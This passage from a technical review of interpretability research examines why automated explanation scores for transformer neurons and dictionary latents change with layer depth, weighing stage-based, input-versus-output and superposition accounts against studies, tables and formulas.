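In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) had people describe 160 neurons, 10 chosen at random from each layer of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. For each neuron, they found the 25 sentence beginnings, out of all those in the training data, that activated it most. A graduate student in language processing then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25, described each one, and labelled it "shallow" (a recurring word or phrase) or "semantic" (a recurring topic).

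The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Shallow patterns dominate layers 1 to 9. For example, one neuron in layer 1 fires on text that ends with "substitutes". Semantic patterns are more common in layers 10 to 16. One neuron in the last layer fires on text about television shows. A neuron in layer 6 combines both kinds of pattern, firing on text about the military that ends with "base" or "bases".

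Geva and colleagues also ran a check that didn't rely on human judgement. For each of 1,600 neurons, they removed the first, the last or a random token from the text that activated it most, and measured how much the activation changed. Removing the last token changed the activation less in the upper layers, as one would expect if neurons there respond less to particular words.

What neurons respond to changes with depth, roughly in line with the second step. The third step is less well supported. In every layer, the students could assign between 65% and 80% of the text to some pattern. They could evidently recognise a topic about as often as a repeated word, so the move from shallow to semantic patterns need not make neurons harder to explain. However, recognising a pattern is easier than predicting activations. A pattern counted if it appeared in as few as three of 25 examples, and with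 3.6 patterns per neuron, an explanation that names one will often miss the others.

The change also comes rather late for the four-stage account, since nine layers out of sixteen is 56% of the way through the model, where feature engineering should be giving way to prediction. One possible answer is that a neuron can belong to both stages. It might fire on text about television and raise the logits of words common in such text, which would make it semantic on its input side and a prediction neuron on its output side. But then a late layer's role no longer implies that its neurons have confusing triggers, so the low scores in the table's third row don't follow from it.

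More recently, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) used stricter labels, though only for layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, halfway through the model's 26 layers. The researchers took 50 random units of each of several kinds. One researcher, who didn't know which kind each unit was, looked at the ten texts that activated each unit most and labelled the unit superficial, conceptual or uninterpretable.

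| Units in layer 13 | Superficial | Conceptual | Uninterpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 6 | 8 | 36 |
| Autoencoder latents | 6 | 9 | 35 |
| Transcoder latents | 16 | 11 | 23 |

By this standard, most units in the middle of the model had no clear pattern, although under the stage view the contextual and semantic features there should be fairly easy to describe. Only about a fifth of the units of each kind were conceptual. Transcoder latents were interpretable more often than the others, mainly because more of them fired on surface patterns such as a particular word. With one annotator and 50 units of each kind, small differences mean little, but the share of uninterpretable units is large enough to suggest that a layer's job may describe only a minority of its units.

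Ye and colleagues also ran automatic tests on all the layers of five models, and one of the tests gives some support to the older finding. In this test, they change one attribute of an entity, such as the continent Japan belongs to, and check whether other attributes, such as its capital, stay the same. Later layers tend to do better, especially when they edit neurons. Ye and colleagues connect this to Geva and colleagues' finding that later layers have more semantic features. However, an edit that does nothing also leaves the other attributes unchanged. In the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, edits to neurons left the other attributes alone 95% of the time but changed the intended one only about 1% of the time. Better scores in later layers are therefore weak evidence of more semantic features unless edits there also change the intended attribute much more often.

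### Simple triggers that are hard to explain

The first row of the table depends on whether early neurons have one trigger or many, and the evidence is divided. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, found many early neurons with a single clear trigger in Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. An OPT neuron's activation is exactly zero when it doesn't fire, so the researchers could record which tokens made each neuron fire. They counted a neuron as a token detector if one to five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations and it fired at least 95% of the time on those tokens.

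The largest model has 5,351 neurons that detect specific tokens. One in layer 5 fires on various spellings of "weather". The tokens a neuron detects are usually variants of the same word, so a short explanation would predict almost everything the neuron does. Different layers mostly detect different tokens, so together they cover over 10,000 tokens, though no single layer covers more than about 1,500.

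But token detectors are rare. A single layer of the 66-billion-parameter model has more than 35,000 neurons, so all 5,351 detectors together amount to less than a sixth of one layer. They can't raise the average score of the early layers much unless neurons that narrowly miss the definition are also easy to explain.

Many of the other neurons in the first half of the model never fire. In some layers of the largest model, over 70% of neurons did not fire once in more than 20 million tokens of varied text, while nearly all neurons in the second half were active. A neuron that never fires has no activating passages, so a pipeline can't explain it and would leave it out of the average. An early layer's score may therefore describe only a minority of its neurons.

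Voita and colleagues also found neurons that fire at certain positions in a text, regardless of the words there. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten such neurons together cover every position. An explainer that reads 32-token passages cut from longer texts cannot detect this pattern, so these neurons should score badly even though they are in early layers and do something simple.

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about early neurons. They studied seven Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, using sparse probes, which are classifiers limited to a few neurons at a time. They tested whether each of more than 100 features had its own neuron or was spread over several by reducing the number of neurons a probe could use from 256 to 1.

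For detokenization, the features were 21 compound words such as "social security" and "prime factors". The researchers looked for neurons that fire on the whole compound but not when either word appears with a different word. They found many that separated the two cases almost perfectly. On a wider range of text, however, the same neurons also fired on many unrelated phrases. For example, neuron 111 in layer 1 of the smallest model responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

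The model can still tell the phrases apart by combining neurons. In one early layer, three neurons each fire on "social security" and on various other things, so none of them reliably identifies the phrase alone, but the sum of their activations separates it from nearly all other text. This works well for phrases because only one two-token phrase can end at any given token, so the model never has to represent two of them at once. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens also allows 2.5 billion possible pairs, far too many for each to have its own neuron.

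This also explains part of the disagreement between the two studies. Voita and colleagues argue that early features are few enough for some to have their own neurons, which is plausible for single tokens. Gurnee and colleagues' argument concerns phrases, which are much more numerous. Model size probably matters too. Voita and colleagues found more dedicated detectors in larger models, both for single tokens and for two- and three-token phrases, and their largest model is almost ten times the size of the largest Pythia in the other study.

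A calculation shows how much sharing a neuron between phrases could lower its score. Imagine a neuron that fires equally strongly on $m$ unrelated phrases, all of them equally rare. The explanation correctly names one of the phrases, and the simulator predicts the neuron's activation on that phrase perfectly but predicts zero everywhere else. The correlation between the true and simulated activations is then approximately

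$$r \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}$$

If the $m$ phrases were equally common among the activating passages in a detection test, the scorer would correctly classify $1/m$ of those passages and all of the non-activating ones, so its balanced accuracy would be $(1 + 1/m)/2$.

| Phrases that activate the neuron | Simulation score | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 9 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
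| 25 | 0.20 | 0.52 |

A dictionary latent that fires on just one of the phrases would get a perfect score of 1 on both tests, while the neuron can score close to chance. Yet the early layer performs the same function in both cases, and each phrase is equally easy to describe. So the stage alone can't determine the score. The score also depends on how the layer distributes its features over neurons, and explanations based on superposition start from this dependence.

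The calculation assumes that the test covers all the phrases equally, but tests based on the strongest activations often don't. When the researchers ran neuron 111 on 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe". An explanation that named only those words would score very well on the strongest passages but miss most of what the neuron responds to. High scores for early neurons, such as those in GPT-2 XL, may therefore overstate how well the explanations describe them.

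Latents in the earliest layers scored lowest in Paulo and colleagues' tests, which is also a problem for the stage view. If superposition were the only obstacle, a dictionary should remove much of it and leave simple detectors that are easy to explain. Either the dictionaries they used don't isolate the word and phrase detectors that the stage view predicts, or detection and fuzzing are poor tests for latents that fire on common tokens.

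### Middle-layer neurons for whole contexts

The second row does better, at least for neurons. In the Pythia models, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons, mostly in the middle layers, that appear to respond to a single broad context. One fires on French text, another on patent documents. A neuron in layer 6 of Pythia 1B fires on the word "return" only in Go code, although many programming languages use it. An explainer should be able to recognise French from a few passages, and that explanation would cover most of what the neuron does.

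The researchers tested the function of these neurons by setting their activation to zero. Removing the French neuron from the 70-million-parameter model raised its loss on French text by 8% on average and left its loss on other text almost unchanged. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, removing one such neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%, perhaps because a larger model spreads the same function across more neurons.

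Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have proved that these neurons have only one meaning. A neuron might also respond to something too rare to appear in their data, and the French neuron fires on French names in English text. The researchers also went looking for features such as French and Go, so they were bound to find neurons that people can name. The random sample from the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, in which 36 of 50 neurons had no clear pattern, is a better guide to a layer's average score.

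To support their contrast between early and middle layers, they also compared neurons' weights. In theory, neurons that respond to many rare features should have large input weights and strongly negative biases, so that they stay inactive unless the input closely matches one of those features. The product of the two is strikingly different in about the first quarter of the layers. The comparison covers all the neurons in each layer, not just those the probes found, but it relies on an idealised model of superposition.

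### Neurons that predict, and neurons that regulate confidence

Geva and colleagues also tested whether a neuron's output matches its trigger. They multiplied the neuron's output weights by the unembedding matrix, took the highest-ranked token, and checked whether that token followed the text that activated the neuron most. In layers 1 to 10, the two tokens almost never matched. From layer 11 onwards, the match rate rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess.

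Geva and colleagues found strong evidence that some late neurons predict the next token, but weak evidence that most of them do. They examined the 100 neurons whose output weights most strongly favoured one token, 97 of which were in layers 11 to 16. One neuron's favoured token was "each", which was also the next word in 68% of the 50 texts that activated the neuron most. Another's was "part", which came next in 92% of its top 50 texts. But for 54 of the 100 neurons, the favoured token didn't come next in any of the 50 texts.

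The neuron for "part" is an example of the units in the table's third row. It fires after "owing in large" in a text about the ship Comet's brief service with the fleet, and the other texts that activate it could be about anything. An explainer given the next word in each passage might detect that it is nearly always "part" and produce a good explanation. If the passage stops where the neuron fires, the explainer has to guess the missing word. The third row's low scores therefore depend on how much text the explainer is given, as well as on what the neuron does.

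In at least 68% of cases, the top token of a layer's whole output differed from the top token of every individual neuron in the layer. This fits prediction ensembling, but it undermines the second step of the argument, because hundreds of neurons may together do a job that isn't visible in any one of them.

The best-understood examples for the last row are entropy neurons, which sit in the final layer and change the model's confidence without much affecting which token it ranks highest. Gurnee and colleagues identified them in GPT-2, and *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how they work. These neurons have large output weights, yet multiplying the weights by the unembedding shows almost no effect on any particular logit. Training penalises large weights, so these presumably serve some function.

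Their effect comes from the normalisation just before the unembedding, which divides the final state $x$ by its standard deviation:

$$\text{logits} = W_U\,\frac{x - m(x)}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(x) + \epsilon}}$$

Here $m(x)$ is the mean of the entries of $x$, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The formula leaves out the learned scale and offset, which the researchers merge into $W_U$ and a constant. In GPT-2 small, about a dozen of the 768 directions in the residual stream have almost no effect on the logits when multiplied by $W_U$. Entropy neurons write almost entirely to these directions. Their output barely changes the numerator's contribution to the logits but increases the denominator, so all the logits shrink together.

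Suppose there are only two tokens, with logits of 2 and 0, so the model gives the first token a probability of 88%. If an entropy neuron adds enough to the state to double its standard deviation, the logits become 1 and 0. The first token's probability then falls to 73%, which lowers the model's confidence without changing its top prediction.

To confirm this, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in the model's loss, first normally and then with the denominator held fixed. For 100 random neurons, holding the denominator fixed made no significant difference. For six entropy neurons, it removed a substantial part of the change in loss, and in some cases most of it. The researchers found entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B.

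They also describe token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. This moves the prediction towards or away from the overall token frequencies, which a model's predictions roughly match when it is very uncertain.

Both kinds of neuron should be hard to explain from text. For example, when the model is repeating a sequence from earlier in the text, entropy neurons lower its confidence in case the repetition breaks off. The sequence could be about anything, and its first appearance may lie outside the passage that the explainer sees. This fits the table's prediction, but it is an inference from how the neurons work, since Stolfo and colleagues measured the neurons' effect on the model and not how well explanations predict their activity. If GPT-2 small has few entropy neurons beyond the six they tested, these neurons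 are also far too rare to change a layer's average score.

Suppression also occurs early in the model. Voita and colleagues found that over 80% of their early token detectors push the residual stream away from the token they detect. The "weather" neuron suppresses "weather" and promotes "patterns" and "conditions". This presumably removes the current word to make room for the next one, which differs from ruling out an unlikely prediction. Still, the neuron is easy to explain, so suppression alone doesn't make a unit hard to describe.

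### Is the link partly true by definition?

The stage view can also be criticized as circular. Lad and colleagues use the unembedding matrix to identify prediction and suppression neurons, so a later finding that lists of output tokens describe late units well partly repeats the rule used to select those units. The logit lens, their method for tracking the model's progress towards a prediction, uses the same matrix.

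The choice of matrix could also affect the depth at which these neurons seem to appear. The rule assumes that a unit's output reaches the end of the model unchanged, so it would miss an early neuron that promotes a token just as reliably through several later layers. Geva and colleagues call it naive to assume that all layers use the same space, and suggest that the assumption may fail in the lower layers. The method may therefore find more prediction neurons after the midpoint partly because it only starts to work there.

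The best reply is that much of the evidence for stages doesn't use this matrix on intermediate layers. Deleting and swapping layers, measuring attention to nearby tokens and probing for word meanings all show differences with depth, as does the tendency of neurons in separately trained copies of GPT-2 to match at similar depths. It also isn't true by definition that late units read well as output tokens. Entropy neurons are in the last layer and have no readable list of tokens. The "weather" neuron is in layer 5 of a very deep model and has a clear list, even though Voita and colleagues selected it only for the token that makes it fire. Geva and colleagues' comparison could also have failed, because the definition of a neuron's favoured token doesn't require that token to come next in the text that activates the neuron.

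This reply works for the claim that layers differ, but it doesn't make output-side scores a fair test of the stage view. Those scores could be higher in late layers simply because late units have fewer layers between them and the output. Input-side scores would be a fairer test because they don't involve the unembedding. On input-side scores, the stage view predicts that late units should be the hardest to explain, but neuron scores recover in the second half of Llama 3.1 8B, which counts against the view.

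## The view that scores depend on describing inputs or outputs

Most pipelines describe and test only what activates a unit. A unit activated by inputs with little in common therefore scores badly, even if its effect on the model's output is easy to describe. If such units are more common in some layers than in others, explanation scores will vary with depth, even if every layer is equally easy to describe when descriptions can use either inputs or outputs.

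Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of a unit that fires mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. Amplifying it makes the model write about war. One needs both facts to say what the unit does, which is to promote the idea of war in business and social settings, as in "trade war" or "bidding war".

Input-side scores should also fall with depth, while output-side scores should rise. Paulo and colleagues point out that to predict from text alone when a unit will fire, an explanation has to approximate all the computation that leads up to the unit. They made this point about more capable models, but it applies to later layers too. A late unit has more layers before it and fewer after it than an early unit, so its triggers should be harder to describe and its effect easier.

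### Explanations that miss the effect

Some of the earliest evidence concerns GPT-2 XL, the language model with the clearest decline in scores. Huang and colleagues (2023) examined the OpenAI team's explanations of its neurons. According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, Huang's team found that the neurons lacked causal influence on the concepts named in their explanations.

This supports only part of the claim. It shows that a description of what activates a neuron can be a poor guide to the neuron's effect, but it doesn't show that a better description of the effect exists. Each layer has thousands of neurons, so many of them may have effects too small to describe.

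The intervention score of Paulo and colleagues tests whether units have effects that a short explanation can capture. The model continues a set of prompts $x$ twice, once normally and once with an intervention $I$ on the unit. A second language model, the scorer, then reads each continuation and assigns a probability to the explanation $z$. The score is the average gain in log-probability:

$$S(I, z) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{i}\big[\log p(z \mid i)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{g}\big[\log p(z \mid g)\big]\Big]$$

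where $i$ is text that the model writes under the intervention and $g$ is text it writes without it. If the explanation has a log-probability of −20 after normal text and −17 after the altered text, it scores 3, which means that the intervention made the explanation about 20 times as probable.

A strong enough intervention makes any unit look interpretable, because the model then writes the same thing whatever the prompt. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare interventions only at equal strength, which they measure by the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the intervention. They also cut each prompt off at the first token on which the latent fires, so the intervention happens where the latent would normally start to act.

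They applied this to latents in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B. The latents scored higher than random ones, especially under stronger interventions. Many latents that scored poorly on the input-side tests, including the "reputation" latent, had effects that the explainer could describe.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that the intervention score correlates negatively with several input-side scores. Arad and colleagues add that the correlation is weak. A weak correlation of either sign is enough to support this view, because it means that an input-side score is a poor predictor of whether a unit's effect can be described. But results from one layer of one model can't show whether units of this kind become more common with depth.

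### Descriptions written from the output side

Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied every layer of four models and compared three ways of writing a description. The three methods differ in the evidence that the explainer, GPT-4o mini, receives.

| Method | What the explainer reads |
|---|---|
| Activating text | The passages on which the unit fires most strongly |
| Vocabulary projection | The 50 tokens that the logit lens ranks highest for the unit and the 50 it ranks lowest |
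| Token change | The 20 tokens at each end of the list of logit changes when the unit is amplified on 32 random prompts |

Vocabulary projection needs only a matrix multiplication. Token change runs the model, so it includes whatever the later layers do to the unit's contribution.

The researchers sampled 40 latents per layer from each dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-2 small, and 80 neurons per layer from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They gave each description an input test and an output test. For the input test, a language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not. The description passed if the unit's peak activation was higher, on average, on the first five. The output test was the steering test with three sets of texts, in which a random guess is right a third of the time.

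Averaged over layers, descriptions from activating text usually did better on the input test, and the other two did better on the output test, in some cases by 15 to 30 percentage points, though not always. The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed for three groups of latents, with 95% margins of error of up to 3 points.

| Latents | Test | Activating text | Vocabulary projection | Token change |
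|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MLP | Input | 56.4 | 20.2 | 25.4 |
| | Output | 49.6 | 48.2 | 53.1 |
| GPT-2 small, residual stream | Input | 44.4 | 23.7 | 25.4 |
| | Output | 44.1 | 42.8 | 43.4 |
| GPT-2 small, MLP | Input | 39.7 | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| | Output | 34.0 | 38.3 | 36.5 |

In all three groups, activating text is far better for predicting triggers. For predicting effects, the methods hardly differ on GPT-2's residual stream, and on its MLP latents they all perform close to chance. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the GPT-2 results noisy and suggest that the model's small size may be the cause. This is still a difficulty for the view, because its evidence is weakest in the family where input-side scores fall most clearly.

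The input test is also easier to pass by chance for neurons than for latents. A latent that doesn't activate on any of the ten sentences fails, because its two averages are both zero. A gated neuron nearly always has some activation, so even a meaningless description would pass about half the time. Descriptions based on activating text pass for 85.6% of the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but that figure can't be compared with the 56.4% for Llama's MLP latents.

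On the output test, vocabulary projection does worse in early layers and gradually improves with depth. The improvement could mean that effects become easier to describe, but the method alone could also produce it, because the logit lens is more reliable for units near the output.

Combining the methods gave the best results on both tests. For GPT-2's residual-stream latents, giving the explainer all three kinds of evidence raised the pass rate on the input test from 44.4% to 60.4%. It seems odd that information about a unit's effect would help so much to predict what activates it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that longer descriptions have more chances to pass, since a sentence counts if even one of its tokens activates the unit.

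They also compared the descriptions from activating text with those from vocabulary projection for 100 latents whose descriptions passed both tests. The two were similar for 41% of the latents. For 23%, they described different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23%, the description from vocabulary projection was a more general version of the one from activating text. The remaining 13% had no clear relation. So for a large minority of latents, a description based only on activating text also gets the latent's effect on the output roughly right.

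Output-side descriptions can also cover units with no activating passages. Up to 29% of the latents in some Gemma 2 dictionaries count as "dead" because they never fired on the sample text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used output-side descriptions to construct prompts that activated 62% of the dead latents they sampled from residual-stream dictionaries, but only 9% of those from MLP dictionaries. Most of the successful prompts were just a start-of-text marker and one token, so the latents may still play little part in ordinary text.

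### Triggers and effects as lists of tokens

The clearest picture of a change with depth comes from Arad and colleagues, who did without written explanations. They took the 20 tokens that the logit lens ranks highest for a latent, a list they call $\ell$, and compared it with the latent's triggers and with its effect. The input score is

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

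where $T$ contains the token with the strongest activation from each of 20 to 100 passages. A latent that fires on "cat" scores 1 if "cat" is also on its list, and 0 if the list contains only words such as "cute".

For the output score, the model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience," while the researchers raise the latent's activation by ten times the highest activation of any latent on that prompt. Let $\ell^*$ be the token from the list that the model then ranks highest, $r$ its rank and $p$ its probability. For each run they compute

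$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r(\ell^*)}{|V|}\right)p(\ell^*) \qquad\qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{normal}}$$

where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. Gemma 2 has 256,000 tokens, so even a token in 1,000th place has its probability multiplied by 0.996. The output score is therefore almost exactly the probability of the likeliest token on the list. A latent that made the model choose evenly among all 20 tokens would score only 0.05, although its effect would be very easy to describe.

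Arad and colleagues scored 100 latents in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using dictionaries on the residual stream. In the first half of each model, input scores tend to be high and output scores near zero. Both are low between about 50% and 66% of the way through. In the last third, input scores are near zero and output scores are much higher. Few latents score high on both, and most score near zero on at least one.

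Two of their examples illustrate the contrast.

| | Latent 9508, layer 8 | Latent 8827, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest tokens on the list | Spellings of "primary" | Forms of "hair" |
| Input score | 0.822 | 0 |
| Output score | 0.000005 | 0.808 |
| Moderate steering | A sentence about a teacher | A sentence about a girl with messy hair |
| Strong steering | Repeats "school" | Repeats "hair" |

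This view depends on there being units like the "hair" latent. None of the tokens that activate it most strongly is a form of "hair", but forcing it on makes the model write about hair.

The "primary" latent fires on "primary", and forcing it on makes the model write "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". That effect is easy to describe. The output score is near zero only because it checks for "primary" and its variants, not "school". Arad and colleagues classify the sentence about a teacher as showing no effect, although it fits the same pattern. The near-zero output scores in the first half of the model therefore show that early latents' effects differ from the tokens the score checks for, not that the effects are obscure.

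Some latents in later layers behave the same way. One in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B fires on "contact", and steering with it fills the text with "lenses". It scores 0.215 on the output side because "lenses" happens to be on its list, where it ranks far below "contact".

Both scores depend on the logit lens, which is known to be unreliable in early layers. Arad and colleagues reply that the logit lens gives coherent lists of tokens for many latents even in layers 0 and 1. For example, one latent in layer 1 fires on "cleared" and "clearing" and has a list of related words. Such lists are readable, but in early layers they may just repeat the tokens that activate the latent. Gemma 2, like GPT-2, uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so a latent that records the current token can look as if it predicts that token. *From Input to Output* also notes that projected tokens in shallow layers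 often resemble the activating tokens. The reply therefore supports the input score much better than the output score.

A high output score seems to identify latents with a usable effect, at least in one model. In the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B, Arad and colleagues steered with latents that already had concept labels, and a judge model rated whether the concept appeared in fluent, relevant text. Keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average rating from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20, and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31. *From Input to Output* did not find a comparable gain in Gemma 2 2B, but it used a different judge, instructions and method of choosing the steering strength.

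### A gap that shrinks with effort

The agent in *From Input to Output* has up to ten rounds to revise two descriptions of each latent, one of what triggers it and one of its effect. The input score is the harmonic mean of how often the latent fires on text that fits the trigger description and how often it stays inactive on similar text that doesn't.

The output score depends on which tokens become more or less likely when the agent amplifies the latent in a passage where it already fires. Let $\Delta(v)$ be the change in the logit of token $v$, and let $T^+$ and $T^-$ be the 30 largest increases and the 30 largest decreases. A judge model sets $a_v = 1$ if the token fits the description and 0 otherwise. The score is

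$$S_{\text{out}} = \frac{\sum_{v \in T^+} a_v\,\Delta(v) \;-\; \sum_{v \in T^-} a_v\,|\Delta(v)|}{\sum_{v \in T^+} \Delta(v)}$$

Suppose that amplifying a latent raises "cute" by 3, "lovely" by 2 and an unrelated token by 1, and lowers "fierce" by 1. The description "affectionate words" scores 5/6, or 0.83. A broader description, "adjectives for animals", would also cover "fierce", which lowers the score to 4/6, or 0.67.

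The researchers applied this to 50 residual-stream latents at each of five depths in Gemma 2 2B. The input scores in the table are harmonic means of the success rates the paper gives for each layer.

| Layer | Input, first attempt | Input, final | Output, first attempt | Output, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.928 | 0.960 | 0.230 | 0.682 |
| 6 | 0.815 | 0.936 | 0.313 | 0.714 |
| 12 | 0.822 | 0.923 | 0.276 | 0.664 |
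| 18 | 0.802 | 0.906 | 0.338 | 0.719 |
| 24 | 0.795 | 0.940 | 0.468 | 0.697 |

The first attempts are some of the best evidence for this view. Triggers are easiest to describe in layer 0 and effects are easiest to describe in layer 24, as they should be if scores depend on whether the test examines inputs or outputs. But the trend is uneven, with most of the fall in input scores between layers 0 and 6 and most of the rise in output scores after layer 18.

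This rise can't come only from the logit lens, because the output score uses actual changes in the model's logits. Scores for token-change descriptions also rose with depth on a smaller sample, from 0.108 in layer 0 to 0.461 in layer 24. But the token-change method uses random prompts, while the output score uses passages in which the latent fires. An early latent's contribution passes through many more layers, so its effect probably depends more on the surrounding text, and random prompts would represent it less well.

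After the descriptions are revised, the gap in output scores between layers 0 and 24 shrinks from 0.238 to 0.015. If this reflects better descriptions, the early latents had describable effects that the first attempt missed, and a low output score for an early layer would measure how hard the description is to find. One early latent, in layer 0, fires on a king of Swaziland and promotes "Prince", "Royal" and "King".

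Some of the convergence probably comes from the procedure. The agent stops once a latent has passed every test, and the pass mark for the output score is 0.5. It has no reason to improve a description from 0.6 to 0.9, so layers that differ in how well they could be described may still end up with similar average scores. The agent also keeps its best round, which helps most where the first attempt was poor. It can change the prompts on which it amplifies the latent and the strength of the amplification, so it may find evidence that fits its description instead of correcting the description. The agent also writes the description from the same token changes that are used to score it. A second judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, agreed with 87.1% of the pass decisions on the output side, but it read the same evidence.

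Other results from the study also give reason not to treat the layers as equal. For a subset of 20 latents per layer, the final output scores were 0.637 in layer 0 and 0.733 in layer 24. In Qwen3 1.7B, even when the agent used strategies it had learned on Gemma, the final output scores ranged from 0.327 in layer 7 to 0.605 in layer 27. The agent did only about half as many rounds of revision on Qwen, so more rounds might have narrowed the range.

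The study also gives a reason to doubt the stronger form of this view. Of the 250 latents in Gemma 2 2B, 215 ended up with descriptions that passed on both the input and output sides. For 63.7% of these, the trigger and effect were different but related, as with a latent that fires on trucks and promotes "freight" and "loading". In 29.3% they had the same meaning, and in 7% they had no clear connection. These percentages are rough, because two human raters agreed on the category for only 70% of a sample. So the effect usually differs from the trigger, but this alone doesn't make the trigger hard to describe. If a low input-side score usually meant a clear effect and an obscure trigger, many latents should have passed only on the output side, but at most 35 of the 250 could have done so.

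### Joining this view to the stages

The input–output view is compatible with the four-stage account. The stages can explain why the function of a layer's units changes with depth, and testing descriptions against only inputs or only outputs can explain why that change affects scores. Detokenization units are easy to describe by the inputs that trigger them, and prediction units by their effects on the output, so a test that uses only inputs makes only the prediction units look hard to explain. Arad and colleagues point out that their output scores rise in the part of the model where Lad and colleagues find prediction neurons.

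The combination explains more than the stage view alone, which predicted low scores for late units but not that a different test would give high ones. But it doesn't cover every kind of unit. Entropy neurons, for example, promote no particular tokens, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that their output-side methods can describe only what tokens can express. These neurons should therefore score low on both input and output tests.

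This view predicts a late fall in input-side scores, but few of the measured curves show one. On the output side, *SAEExplainer* found the opposite of the predicted pattern in Gemma 2 9B, where scores were lowest at 90% depth. That contradicts the high output scores that Arad and colleagues found late in the same model. One possible reason is that their score is high when a latent promotes a single token, which is little evidence of how well a written explanation fits.

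Arad and colleagues found a band of middle layers where input and output scores are both low, which is a further difficulty for this view. If units simply changed from detecting inputs to shaping outputs, output scores should begin to rise as input scores fall. Arad and colleagues suggest that the latents in this band may have intermediate roles. That would fit the feature-engineering stage, since a latent that mainly prepares information for later layers need not match either the current token or the next one. But this explanation supports the stages more than the input–output view, because it implies that some units are hard to describe by either their inputs or their outputs.

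Alternatively, the band may result from comparing latents with lists of single tokens. A latent for texts about television might fire on hundreds of different words and make hundreds of others slightly more likely. It would score near zero on both measures, even though a person could describe it in three words. In Gemma 2 2B, the band covers roughly layers 13 to 17, and CE-Bench's measure of how well latents separate subjects peaks at layers 10 and 15. Latents that score low on token lists could therefore still respond to clear subjects.

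The agent's results support this reading. Layers 12 and 18 lie just outside the band, and latents in both ended with input scores above 0.9 and output scores of at least 0.66. Layer 18 has the lowest final input score of the five layers and layer 12 has the lowest final output score, so scores may really be somewhat lower around the middle. But the differences from neighbouring layers are at most about 0.06, which is small for samples of 50 latents.

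## The view that scores reflect superposition, dictionaries and scoring choices

Explanation scores could also change with depth even if the layers do the same job. A neuron's score depends on how many features the layer uses it to represent, and a latent's score depends on the dictionary it belongs to. Both scores also depend on the test text and on the language models that write and check the explanations. If any of these factors differs between two layers, their average scores can differ too.

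### Superposition in neurons

If superposition lowers neuron scores, those scores should be lowest in the layers where features are most crowded. Latents should also outscore neurons by the widest margin in those layers, because a dictionary is supposed to separate the features.

Latents do score higher than neurons overall. In Llama 3.1 8B, Paulo and colleagues found a median fuzzing score of 0.81 for latents of the residual stream and 0.54 for neurons, compared with 0.51 for a randomly chosen explanation. The neuron score counts only the 256 most active neurons on each token. Counting only the top 32 raised the neuron score by 0.01 in Llama and 0.03 in Gemma 2 9B, so having too many neurons active at once is not the main reason they score badly. Superposition is a more likely reason.

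It is less clear that superposition explains the trend with depth. Gurnee and colleagues compared neurons' weights in Pythia, and their results suggest that superposition is heaviest in the early layers. Neuron scores should therefore start low and rise, but in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 8B they start high and fall. Tests that use the strongest activations may hide superposition, which would explain why early scores are higher than expected but not why scores fall afterwards.

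### Transformers with random weights

If a layer's job determined its scores, they should be much lower in a network whose layers have never learned a job. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions:

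- one in which they replaced all the weights with random numbers, keeping the mean and variance of each trained matrix;
- one in which they did the same but kept the trained embedding and unembedding;
- the model as it was before training began.

They also ran a control in which the trained model received a new random vector each time a token appeared, so tokens had no consistent representation and explanations should fail. For every version, they trained autoencoders on the residual stream at several depths. Llama 3.1 70B then explained 100 latents from each autoencoder, and the researchers scored the explanations by fuzzing.

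In Pythia 6.9B, the scores of the trained and random versions overlap across layers, while the control stays near chance. In the smallest model, the random versions score relatively low, and the gap between trained and random versions narrows as models get larger. The gap in the smallest model agrees with earlier work on one-layer transformers, where explanation scores separated trained from random models.

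In the models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, explanation scores fall with depth in both the trained and random versions. In the model with one billion parameters, scores don't fall overall in either version. A decline in scores therefore doesn't require stages, since it also occurs in networks that have learned nothing.

Random networks can have readable latents because they preserve some of the structure of their input. Suppose that a token's vector $x$ is a sum of a few active features $z$ with directions $D$, plus noise $\varepsilon$. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

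$$x = Dz + \varepsilon \quad\Rightarrow\quad Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

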